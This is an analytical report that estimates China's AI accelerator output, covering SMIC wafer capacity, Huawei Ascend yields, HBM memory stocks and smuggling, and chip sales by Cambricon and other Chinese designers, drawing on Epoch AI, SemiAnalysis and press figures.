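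Purchases on that scale are a good reason to expect more capacity, but it is hard to estimate from them how many wafers China will make. ASML's NXT:1980 scanner, which China can still import for some plants, can print both 7 nm chips and older types, so a customs record cannot show which it will make. Buyers also stockpile machines before new controls take effect, and Huawei has bought some to copy. As Chinese toolmakers improve, imports will become an even less reliable guide to capacity.

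### The share that goes to Ascends

Phone processors compete with AI accelerators for the same production lines. At 70 per cent yield, a wafer provides about 320 Kirin processors, compared with 14 good dies for the 910C. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave Ascends a relatively small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense. Assuming Huawei needed 30 million phone processors a year, they would take about 7,800 wafers a month, or 39 per cent of the lower capacity estimate and 17 per cent of the higher one.

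Patel and colleagues expected this competition to ease because Xiaomi and Oppo could get their phone chips from TSMC instead of SMIC. Their argument is weaker now that TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers.

Nikkei Asia's sources say that central and local authorities also help decide which chip designers get capacity, and that Huawei gets priority over Cambricon, Alibaba and others. The House Select Committee on China cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour. Officials could therefore change the share without adding machines or announcing the decision.

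### Eight months from wafer to chip

3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished dies, and that packaging and assembly take another two months. TSMC's 7 nm wafers take 90 to 100 days. Multi-patterning explains some of the extra time, but TSMC's first 7 nm process also did not use EUV and was much faster, so SMIC may have too few of the better scanners.

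A long production cycle delays dies and slows attempts to improve the yield, but it does not by itself reduce the number of dies a factory makes in a year. Dies that SMIC finishes in 2026 come from wafers it started between July 2025 and June 2026. Capacity at the end of 2025 is therefore a better basis for estimating 2026 output than the larger capacity SMIC may have by December 2026.

It also means that the factory always holds many unfinished wafers. If SMIC starts 5,000 Ascend 950 wafers a month, about 30,000 are in production at any time. At 35 per cent yield, they will become 1.5 million good dies, enough for 750,000 packages. An inspector who counted only finished dies and chips on the day a halt began would miss all of these unfinished wafers.

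### What the inputs give together

The next table applies the formula to the Ascend 950. The shares are assumptions, since nobody outside China knows the true one.

| Advanced wafers a month | Share for Ascends | Yield | Good dies a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 20% | 1.4 million |
| 20,000 | 40% | 35% | 4.8 million |
| 45,000 | 20% | 35% | 5.4 million |
| 45,000 | 40% | 50% | 15.4 million |

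None of these inputs is absurd, but the highest result is eleven times the lowest, so a forward calculation of this kind cannot provide a reliable count of Chinese dies.

The calculation is more useful for finding mistakes. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, the limit would be 1.6 million a month even if every die worked, so they must mean millions a year. According to 3DTested, SemiAnalysis forecast more than 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026, using half of SMIC's advanced capacity at a yield below 50 per cent. If that capacity is 60,000 wafers a month, those inputs give less than 3.6 million dies for the quarter.

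The formula can also estimate how many wafers a given number of finished chips requires. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. If 80 per cent of packages survive, these chips need about 2.7 million dies, which take some 4,400 wafers a month at 35 per cent yield or 7,800 at 20 per cent. SMIC could supply either amount comfortably if it makes 45,000 wafers a month. If it makes only 20,000, and Huawei's phones take 7,800 of them, the lower yield would leave about 4,400 for all other customers. Memory is probably the tighter limit on Huawei, as both Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis believe, but if the lower capacity figure is right, wafer supply is nearly as tight.

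### The official estimate of 200,000

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress the US government's best-known estimate at a House hearing on 12 June 2025 (*Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, a news report, quotes him as saying that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. He warned that China was catching up quickly and that the figure should not give the United States "a false sense of security".

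This figure is closer than it looks to the 805,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship that year, because people who estimate Chinese production count different things. The last column of this table converts each figure into logic dies, ignoring packaging losses.

| Estimate for 2025 | Published figure | What it counts | In logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | At most 200,000 | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips | 400,000, if all were 910Cs |
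| JP Morgan | 600,000 to 650,000 | Dies from Chinese factories, scaled to 700 mm² | 630,000 to 680,000 |
| Bloomberg | Up to 1 million | Dies available to Huawei, including stock | Up to 1 million |
| Mizuho | More than 700,000 | Ascend 910-series chips | More than 700,000, or twice that if all were 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues, shipments | 805,000 | Chips with dies from TSMC or SMIC | 1.46 million |
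| Patel and colleagues, SMIC | 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs | Chips for which SMIC could make the dies | Almost 2.5 million |

Kessler's number can be read most charitably as covering finished packages with dies from Chinese factories. At an 80 per cent packaging yield, JP Morgan's figure for local dies would be enough for 250,000 to 270,000 910Cs, which is not much more than Kessler's 200,000. The shipments of 805,000 include chips that Huawei built from TSMC's dies, which someone estimating what China could produce might reasonably leave out.

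Another possible source for the number is what Huawei told its customers. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei had told them it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. It also reports that Huawei was keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and perhaps some state projects, which an estimate based on what customers heard would miss. Bloomberg's sources also say that output improved meaningfully over the summer, after Kessler had spoken.

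Kessler does not appear to have explained the definition in public, so this reconciliation is partly guesswork. Zafar, in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, took the number as a limit on how many Ascends China could make. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) presented it as a response to lawmakers' worries that China was gaining ground. If Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis are right about 2025, using the number as a count of new Ascends worldwide would miss about 600,000 of them. Kessler's written testimony to the House a year later, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), gave no new estimate of Huawei's output.

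Of JP Morgan's and SemiAnalysis's figures for SMIC, one is about four times the other. Definitions cannot explain the gap, since both figures describe dies that Chinese factories could make in 2025. The lower figure fits better with Bloomberg's report that Huawei expected no more than a million dies that year, including its stock. It also fits with the TSMC dies that TechInsights found in its 910C samples, though the samples were few.

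For the 910Bs and 910Cs it built from 2024 to 2026, Huawei needed about 630,000 more dies than the largest estimate of its supply from TSMC. If JP Morgan is right, SMIC's dies from 2025 alone would cover most or all of that shortfall. Any more that SMIC made for those models in 2024 or 2026 would leave some of the TSMC stock unused.

### Estimates for 2026

Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to raise its total to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, again counting inventory. The plan was for 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four, which would use all 1.6 million and leave none for packaging losses. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to provide 800,000 to 850,000 of its 700 mm² dies.

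Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million finished Ascends implies about 3 million dies, nearly double Bloomberg's number. Much of the increase comes from the switch to smaller dies. If all of Bloomberg's dies were the size of the 910C's, their total area would be about 1.06 billion square millimetres. The total for Epoch AI's dies is about 1.43 billion, only a third more. Die counts from before and after the 950 are therefore comparable only if adjusted for area, as JP Morgan does.

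In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China quoted a press report that the White House had relied on a far higher estimate when it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to that report, officials expected Huawei's capacity for the 910C to reach "a few million" in 2026. The committee doubted that China could make the chip at scale without TSMC, or even at all.

Making two million 910Cs, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the year, would take 5 million dies, allowing for packaging losses. At a 30 per cent yield, those dies would require about 17,400 wafers a month, most of the advanced output that Nikkei Asia reported for all of China. If the higher estimate of SMIC's capacity is right, the company could have made them by using nearly 40 per cent of its advanced lines for Ascend chips.

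## Estimating finished Ascend chips from the supply of memory

A count of logic dies, even a perfect one, overstates how many Ascends exist, because each package also needs memory and China has had less memory than logic. The scarcer part sets the total:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

An Ascend 910C needs two logic dies and eight 16 GB HBM stacks. If Huawei had 2 million dies and 4 million stacks, it would have enough dies to start 1 million 910Cs but enough stacks for only 500,000. At an 80 per cent packaging yield, it would finish 400,000 chips and have 1 million dies left over.

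The supply of each part limits how many chips Huawei can finish, so an investigator who knows only the memory supply can still estimate the maximum number of chips with HBM that Huawei could have made. The true number is lower if logic dies or packaging are scarcer than memory.

There is good evidence that memory has been the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues estimated far more SMIC dies for 2025 than Huawei's shipments needed. They point to that year's trade talks, in which China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to chip-printing machines. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs held back production.

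### What is left of the foreign stock

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks directly. They estimate that 7 million of these went between 2 December 2024, when BIS announced its controls, and 31 December, when companies had to comply. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* also gives the 7 million figure and values those stacks at more than $1 billion, or over $140 each.

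Patel and colleagues wrote that 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They divided 13 million by eight, the number of stacks per chip, without accounting for failed packages or for memory that went to other Chinese companies. Epoch AI accounted for both in September 2026, when it calculated how much of the stock Huawei still had at the start of that year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
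|---|---|---|
| Foreign stacks bought before the controls | | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 13.0 million × 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, four stacks each | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 | 1.5 million |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, eight stacks each | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 | 2.8 million |
| Further 910Cs this could supply | 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 | 280,000 chips |

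The divisions by 0.8 reflect the packaging yield and treat the memory in failed packages as lost.

The estimate depends heavily on Huawei's share of the foreign stacks, which Epoch AI assumes. Each ten percentage points changes the estimate by 130,000 chips. If Huawei got 70 per cent of the stacks, it had enough left for 150,000 more 910Cs, but at 60 per cent it had almost none left.

Whether the foreign stock of memory still mattered in 2026 also depends on which chips used it. Epoch AI subtracts the memory in 910,000 Ascends, which it says Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, and describes the 13 million stacks as purchases from the last few months of 2024. But Patel and colleagues, who published the figure a year earlier, seem to present it as everything China had procured. If so, the memory in chips Huawei made earlier in 2024 should also be subtracted. Patel and colleagues put total Ascend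 shipments for 2024 and 2025 at 1.31 million. Subtracting the memory for all of those, and treating every 2024 chip as a 910B, leaves enough for fewer than 60,000 more 910Cs.

### Four sources of memory in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 adds up the chips that each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
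| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stock | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

The estimate of 430,000 910Cs adds 150,000 to the 280,000 from the stock calculation, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory in some of the 910Cs it made in 2025, which left more of the old stock for 2026. This may conflict with its assumption that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, because those newer generations have a different interface from the HBM2E that made up most of the stock for the 910C. If the 910C could not use the newer memory, Huawei would presumably have saved it for the 950DT. The same number of gigabytes would make about 200,000 950DTs, so the total for 2026 would hardly change, but it would include fewer 910Cs and more 950DTs.

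The 950DT cannot use the old stock. Even its smaller version, with 96 GB of HBM, needs four 24 GB stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship only this version in 2026, because CXMT is more likely to be able to build eight-die stacks than the twelve-die stacks that the 144 GB version needs. If Huawei shipped the larger version instead, it could make only two-thirds as many chips from the same supply of memory.

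Half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a production plan that Tom's Hardware reported, not from a memory calculation. Epoch AI checks only that China made enough ordinary memory to carry out the plan. It notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both press reports describe what Huawei planned, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

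### Inferring smuggling from distributors' revenue

Patel and colleagues describe how CoAsia and Faraday, which Epoch AI calls distributors for Samsung, allegedly supplied China with non-functional chips that carried HBM. Both companies report their revenue every month, and some analysts suspect that sharp increases came from sales of restricted memory.

Epoch AI uses this suspicion to estimate a number of chips in four steps. It estimates the two companies' normal revenue and treats anything above that as revenue from smuggled HBM. It then divides the excess by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, assigns 80 per cent of the memory to Huawei, and divides that share by the memory in each chip.

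The estimate can be used to calculate how much the smuggled memory sold for. The 80,000 950DTs estimated for 2026 contain 7.7 million GB. If a fifth of packages fail and a fifth of the smuggled memory goes to other companies, the distributors must have sold about 12 million GB, for $180 million. Enough memory for 150,000 910Cs in 2025 implies sales of about $450 million.

Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative" and says readers should treat it as a scenario. Revenue can jump for reasons other than smuggling, and the size of the excess depends on what the estimator considers normal. The two groups of analysts also interpret the same companies' accounts differently. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that this route had closed after they exposed it, because revenue had returned to normal, but Epoch AI includes new smuggled memory in 2026.

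The fixed price of $15 per gigabyte is another weak point, and it probably overstates the volume in 2026. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by the technology news site The Information, in which a Shenzhen broker said that a unit of HBM3E had gone from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is a 24 GB stack, $15 per gigabyte comes to $360, which fits the old price well, but the new price is about $167 per gigabyte. At the new price, $180 million of excess revenue would correspond to enough memory for only about 7,000 950DTs. The true figure should be well above that, because the distributors surely received much less than the final buyers in Shenzhen paid.

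Other errors make the estimate too low, because the method misses every smuggler whose accounts are private. One of the smugglers in The Information's investigation ran a chip design firm that ordered processors too weak for data centres. According to Stan, packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and South-East Asia bonded Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these decoys, which then went to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers took them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heated the packages until the solder softened, lifted off the memory and threw the processors away. Many stacks cracked or warped on the way, so even an exact count of those that left the packaging plants would be higher than the number Huawei could use.

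The trick relies on the December 2024 rule, which bans exports of HBM on its own but classifies a package by its processor if the package is mainly for processing. The tighter foundry rule of November 2026 may not stop it, because that rule's presumption covers only the 16/14 nm generation and newer, and a smuggler could order decoys made on an older process.

Stan notes that the extent of the trade is unclear and quotes TechRadar's criticism that the investigation relied on anonymous dealers and reported no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they complied with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

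The evidence that Huawei is short of memory is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much smugglers bring in. The Information reported that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM, and had told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. At $4,000 a stack, the memory for one 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the whole chip. Customers who supply their own memory also make the total supply harder to count, because Huawei's purchase records would not include what they bought.

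### The Ascend 950PR and memory that is not HBM

The 950PR and the 950DT have the same logic dies and peak speed, but different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second (TB/s), while the 950DT reaches 4 TB/s. The 910C also has 128 GB, with twice the bandwidth of the 950PR.

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. Huawei was mass-producing the chip in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. A purported photograph of the package also shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI says CXMT may instead have made custom memory for Huawei that fits neither category.

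Slow memory limits some kinds of work more than others. When a language model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. During prefill the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so the logic dies stay busy even if memory is slow. The chip then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode, and has to read the model's weights again at each step. A 950PR takes 0.08 seconds to read its full memory, compared with 0.04 for a 910C, so if weights filled the memory of both chips, each decode step would take at least twice as long on the 950PR.

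Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill. Ordinary training, like prefill, processes many tokens together, so a 950PR may lose less performance there than in decode. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of decode because the model writes long answers and learns from how well they score. For this reason, Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR and similar memory for training as well as for large-scale inference. Anyone who enforces a limit on training would still have to count the 950PR, since a laboratory could use it for the work it does well and use other chips for the rest.

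The supply of HBM cannot be used to count 950PRs, however. Allowing for packaging losses, the 750,000 950PRs need about 120 million GB of memory, enough for 10 million phones with 12 GB each. In the second quarter of 2026, CXMT took 10 per cent of the world's revenue from DRAM, the class of memory that includes both LPDDR and HBM. It can easily supply the memory for these chips, and its total output is little help in estimating how much went to Huawei.

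Without a limit set by memory supply, investigators have to go back to estimating output from logic dies. At the illustrative 35 per cent die yield used earlier, 750,000 950PRs would take about 3,100 SMIC wafers a month. Nobody outside China can say whether Huawei received that many wafers or twice as many. The memory method works best when HBM is scarce and every Ascend needs it, but that scarcity led Huawei to build an Ascend without HBM.

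### How much HBM CXMT and XMC make

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the main domestic source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI uses figures from SemiAnalysis, which estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will be starting 30,000 a month at the end of 2026.

CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in December 2026, so multiplying that rate by twelve would overstate the memory available for chips finished that year. Epoch AI also allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip, so chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If the rate rises in a straight line during 2026, CXMT starts about 86,000 HBM wafers from January to July, and no more than 25,000 in the last five months of 2025. The total is at most about 111,000 wafers,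 compared with 360,000 for a full year at the December rate. In Epoch AI's model, adjusting for the gradual increase and the five-month delay reduces the number of Ascends with domestic HBM by a factor of four.

XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan owned by the memory maker YMTC, plans to make HBM with Huawei, according to Zuhair's *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026*. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM and 75 per cent of CXMT's. Huawei would need about 1.2 million stacks from the two companies for its 240,000 950DTs.

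Korean press reports differ on CXMT's progress. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, citing ET News, says that CXMT is converting about 20 per cent of its DRAM output to HBM. That is more than twice the 8.6 per cent of wafers implied by SemiAnalysis's estimates for 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, citing ZDNet Korea, says that CXMT was still testing its HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it within the year.

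Later news fits the slower account better. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. By late October, according to Reuters, the company had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and one source said it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. A month later, Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume.

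These reports make the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look too high for 2026. CXMT may have made HBM3 for Huawei that the reports on HBM3E do not cover, but 1.2 million usable stacks by the autumn would count as volume production. If CXMT and XMC supplied half as many, Huawei's total would fall from 1.5 million chips to 1.38 million. If they supplied none, it would be 1.26 million. The annual total therefore depends fairly little on Chinese HBM, which only 240,000 of the chips would use.

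Because CXMT's yields are low, its output could also rise quickly without new machines. Raising the yield from 20 to 30 per cent would produce 50 per cent more stacks from the same number of wafers. An outsider who counted only wafers would miss the increase.

### Huawei's own memory

Huawei says it has designed its own memory for the 950 series. 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, writes that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, announced two types in September 2025 and described both as high-bandwidth memory. HiBL 1.0 is the cheaper type and is meant for prefill and recommendation systems. HiZQ 2.0 is meant for training and decode, and gives the full 950DT its 144 GB of capacity and 4 TB/s of bandwidth.

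Huawei labels HiBL 1.0, the memory in its 950PR, as HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is not HBM in the usual sense. Anyone who took the label literally would subtract enough memory for 750,000 chips from the HBM supply, even though those chips probably used none of it.

A Huawei brand on HBM also doesn't show who made the DRAM inside. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* called it surprising that CXMT had sent HBM samples to Huawei, since the 950 series was supposed to use Huawei's proprietary types of HBM. A possible explanation is that Huawei designs the stack and CXMT, XMC or a foreign company supplies the dies, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

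Huawei is also working on a more unusual custom HBM. The draft programme of ISSCC, a major chip design conference, lists a Huawei paper on it for 16 February 2027. According to 王, the design bonds five whole wafers together, includes the memory controllers, and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard. 李 (2026), in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*, explains that the conference accepts only designs that their developers have built and measured, so working silicon must exist. Huawei may still be unable to mass-produce it, and 王 reports that it is unclear whether the design is linked to the memory planned for Ascends. If such a design reached production, estimates based on CXMT's HBM wafers might miss its output entirely.

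### Why SemiAnalysis expected a fall

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei's output would drop in 2026. They expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory. A year later, Epoch AI expected output to nearly double. The table compares the top of the SemiAnalysis range with Epoch AI's median.

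| Source of memory | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 300,000 | 240,000 | −60,000 |
| Foreign stock | 0 | 430,000 | +430,000 |
| New smuggling | 0 | 80,000 | +80,000 |
| Memory other than HBM | 0 | 750,000 | +750,000 |
| Total | 300,000 | 1.5 million | +1.2 million |

The two groups agree closely about Chinese HBM, although they disagree about everything else. Two million stacks of 16 GB hold 32 million GB, and Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs implies a need for about 29 million GB, including packaging losses.

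Smuggling accounts for relatively little of it. Patel and colleagues said that their forecast assumed none, and that Huawei could make more chips if some HBM got through. They were more confident that the stock would be gone. The calculation for 2024 and 2025 showed that this conclusion follows if all of Huawei's production in those years drew on the 13 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that enough memory remains for several hundred thousand chips, because it subtracts fewer chips and adds the memory that smuggling saved.

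The largest difference is the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and rejected it as unsuitable for the most demanding work. Later the same month, Huawei announced the 950 series, including the 950PR for the part of the work that slower memory can handle. The objection still applies to decode, but Patel and colleagues did not foresee that Huawei would build a chip to which it mostly doesn't apply.

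Their forecast looks more plausible if it covers only Ascends with HBM. Epoch AI's figures give 750,000 of those in 2026, slightly fewer than the 800,000 Ascends of all kinds that it estimates for 2025. If CXMT's volume production slips into 2027, the drop will be larger.

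## Counting accelerators from designers other than Huawei

Huawei shares SMIC's wafers and China's small supply of memory with at least nine other designers of AI accelerators. ChinaTalk's figures for the nine add up to 1.2 million chips, almost as many as the 1.25 million Ascends it counts. But these other chips are much weaker, and contribute only about 204,000 of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese designers.

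T-Head is Alibaba's chip subsidiary, and Kunlunxin is Baidu's. Cambricon grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2016. Hygon sells server processors as well as accelerators. The other designers are smaller, specialized companies.

| Designer | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Manufacturer | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 470,000 | 0.15 | 70,500 | SMIC | Statement by Alibaba |
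| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 0.13 | 25,800 | SMIC, earlier Samsung | Market research |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.26 | 44,000 | SMIC | Units in its annual report |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.17 | 26,600 | Unknown | Market research |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 0.19 | 15,000 | Unknown, earlier probably TSMC | Outside estimate |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 0.18 | 9,600 | Unknown, earlier probably TSMC | Units disclosed for its listing |
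| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 0.15 | 3,800 | SMIC | Revenue |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 0.24 | 6,100 | SMIC, earlier probably TSMC | Revenue |
| Biren | 12,000 | 0.19 | 2,300 | SMIC | Revenue |

The entries for SMIC come mainly from TrendForce, which lists six of these designers, along with Huawei, as users of SMIC's N+2 process. These entries describe current production, and other foundries made some of the older chips. Samsung, for example, made Baidu's first Kunlun chip.

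Several of the smaller companies' figures stop in the middle of 2025, so the table is out of date. It also leaves out the smallest designers. Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* reports more than 10,000 units each for two of them, Sunrise and Tsingmicro, but these are orders. At the average speed of the chips in the table, 10,000 units would add only 1,700 H100e.

### The count of 1.65 million

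The market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million accelerator cards from Chinese companies in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Huawei shipped about 812,000 of them, which leaves about 838,000 from the other Chinese companies. T-Head shipped 265,000, and Kunlunxin and Cambricon 116,000 each. IDC's percentages for the next three imply about 82,500 cards from Hygon, 66,000 from MetaX and 49,500 from Iluvatar.

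The Huawei figure is close to Epoch AI's 800,000, and the Cambricon figure is within 2 per cent of the company's reported sales. Iluvatar's figure of 49,500 is harder to accept. Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU maker Iluvatar CoreX seeks 475 million in Hong Kong listing* (2025) puts Iluvatar's sales for the first half of 2025 at 6,200 Tiangai training cards and 9,500 Zhikai inference cards. Iluvatar would have had to sell more than twice as many cards in the second half to reach 49,500.

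MetaX's revenue suggests that many of its cards were smaller products than the one ChinaTalk used for its conversion. The company took in 1.24 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Chinese AI Chip Firms See Big Sales Growth After US Export Curbs* (2026). If it sold three-quarters of IDC's 66,000 cards in that time, the average price was about 25,000 yuan. Cambricon charged more than twice as much for a chip of similar speed. MetaX may have charged less for comparable chips, but that is less likely.

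Counting cards gives a small inference card the same weight as a large training chip, which can change a national figure a great deal. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" cloud accelerators in 2026, 136 per cent more than in 2025. That implies shipments of about 900,000 in 2025, 750,000 fewer than IDC's figure.

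Small cards cannot explain the whole gap between the IDC and DIGITIMES totals. If all 812,000 of Huawei's cards were high-end, the DIGITIMES total would leave 88,000 for the other designers combined, fewer than Cambricon sold of its main chip alone. DIGITIMES must therefore have excluded some Ascends or started from lower estimates. Its growth rate should not be used to project IDC's total to 2026, a calculation that would give 3.9 million cards.

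### Working through Cambricon's accounts

Dividing a listed company's published revenue by an average chip price gives the number of chips it sold, but the price is hard to find. Cambricon is the best case to work through because its annual report for 2025 also gives the number of units it made (127,673) and sold (117,436). Epoch AI, which has added Cambricon to its dataset of chip sales, uses those figures to work out how many were Siyuan 590s, the company's main accelerator.

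The rest were mostly edge chips, which are small processors for devices outside data centres. They are so cheap that they add little revenue, but including them would distort a count of units.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All units sold in 2025 | Filed by Cambricon | 117,436 |
| Price of an edge chip in 2024 | 6.54 million yuan ÷ 13,901 | 471 yuan |
| Edge chips sold in 2025 | 3.393 million yuan ÷ 471 | 7,204 |
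| Siyuan 590s sold in 2025 | 117,436 − 7,204 | 110,232 |
| Price of a Siyuan 590 | 6.48 billion yuan ÷ 110,232 | About 58,800 yuan |
| Computing power sold | 110,232 × 0.26 | 28,700 H100e |

The 13,901 edge chips in the second row are the least certain figure. Epoch AI subtracted the number of chips Cambricon made in 2024 from the number it sold, assuming that every chip it made was a Siyuan 590. But Cambricon's production figure covers all its products, so some of the 13,901 may have been accelerators from older stock. This uncertainty has a limited effect on the 2025 estimate. Cambricon sold about 103,000 Siyuan 590s that year if edge chips really cost half as much, and it cannot have sold more than 117,436.

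Press forecasts were less accurate. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* gives a forecast of 142,000 units for 2025, a fifth more than Cambricon sold.

For 2026, Cambricon has so far reported revenue but not the number of chips sold. 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), the company's third-quarter report, shows revenue of 9.53 billion yuan for the first nine months. At the same price of 58,800 yuan per chip, that is 162,000 chips, or about 42,000 H100e. If Cambricon raised its prices by 20 to 50 per cent, as Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had done, the number falls to between 108,000 and 135,000. A new model, the Siyuan 690, may also have raised the average price. In that case the estimated number of chips would be too high, but the estimated computing power might be about right, since a faster chip costs more.

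### Inventory and supplier payments

Revenue covers only chips that customers have bought, but Cambricon's balance sheet gives some idea of how many more are on the way. 寒武纪's *2025年年度报告* (2026) states that neither the company nor its subsidiaries manufacture anything directly, so its accounts should record nearly everything that goes into a chip as a purchase.

Cambricon's inventory rose from 4.94 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.67 billion at the end of September 2026. Accountants generally value inventory at cost, so the increase should be divided by the cost of a chip, not its selling price. Cambricon's costs in 2025 were about 45 per cent of its revenue, or about 26,400 yuan per chip. At that cost, the increase of 6.72 billion yuan would pay for 254,000 chips.

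The 254,000 are probably not finished chips. In 2025 Cambricon made 10,237 more units than it sold. Those units would account for at most 270 million yuan, or about 5 per cent, of its inventory at the end of that year. Unless Cambricon also held a large stock of older products, most of the rest must have been memory, logic dies and unfinished work. The 254,000 figure is therefore a rough ceiling on the extra chips Cambricon could build from the inventory it has added in 2026. Higher memory prices would lower that ceiling.

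The supplier accounts support the view that Cambricon has been buying heavily. The bills and notes it owed suppliers grew from 1.1 billion yuan to 6.8 billion, and its advance payments to them grew from 0.7 billion to 3.0 billion. If the inventory had grown only because old chips were not selling, Cambricon would have had no reason to quadruple its advance payments. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) likewise interprets the figures as Cambricon locking in manufacturing capacity. But customers had paid Cambricon little in advance, and 李 (2026), in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*, cautions that the inventory has yet to turn into sales.

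Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that the company's plan for the year included up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s. Sales of 162,000 in nine months are behind that pace, but Cambricon seems to have bought enough material to approach it. The accounts do not show whether it has the right mix of parts, because logic dies with no memory to go beside them could have the same book value as parts ready for packaging.

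### Companies with less to go on

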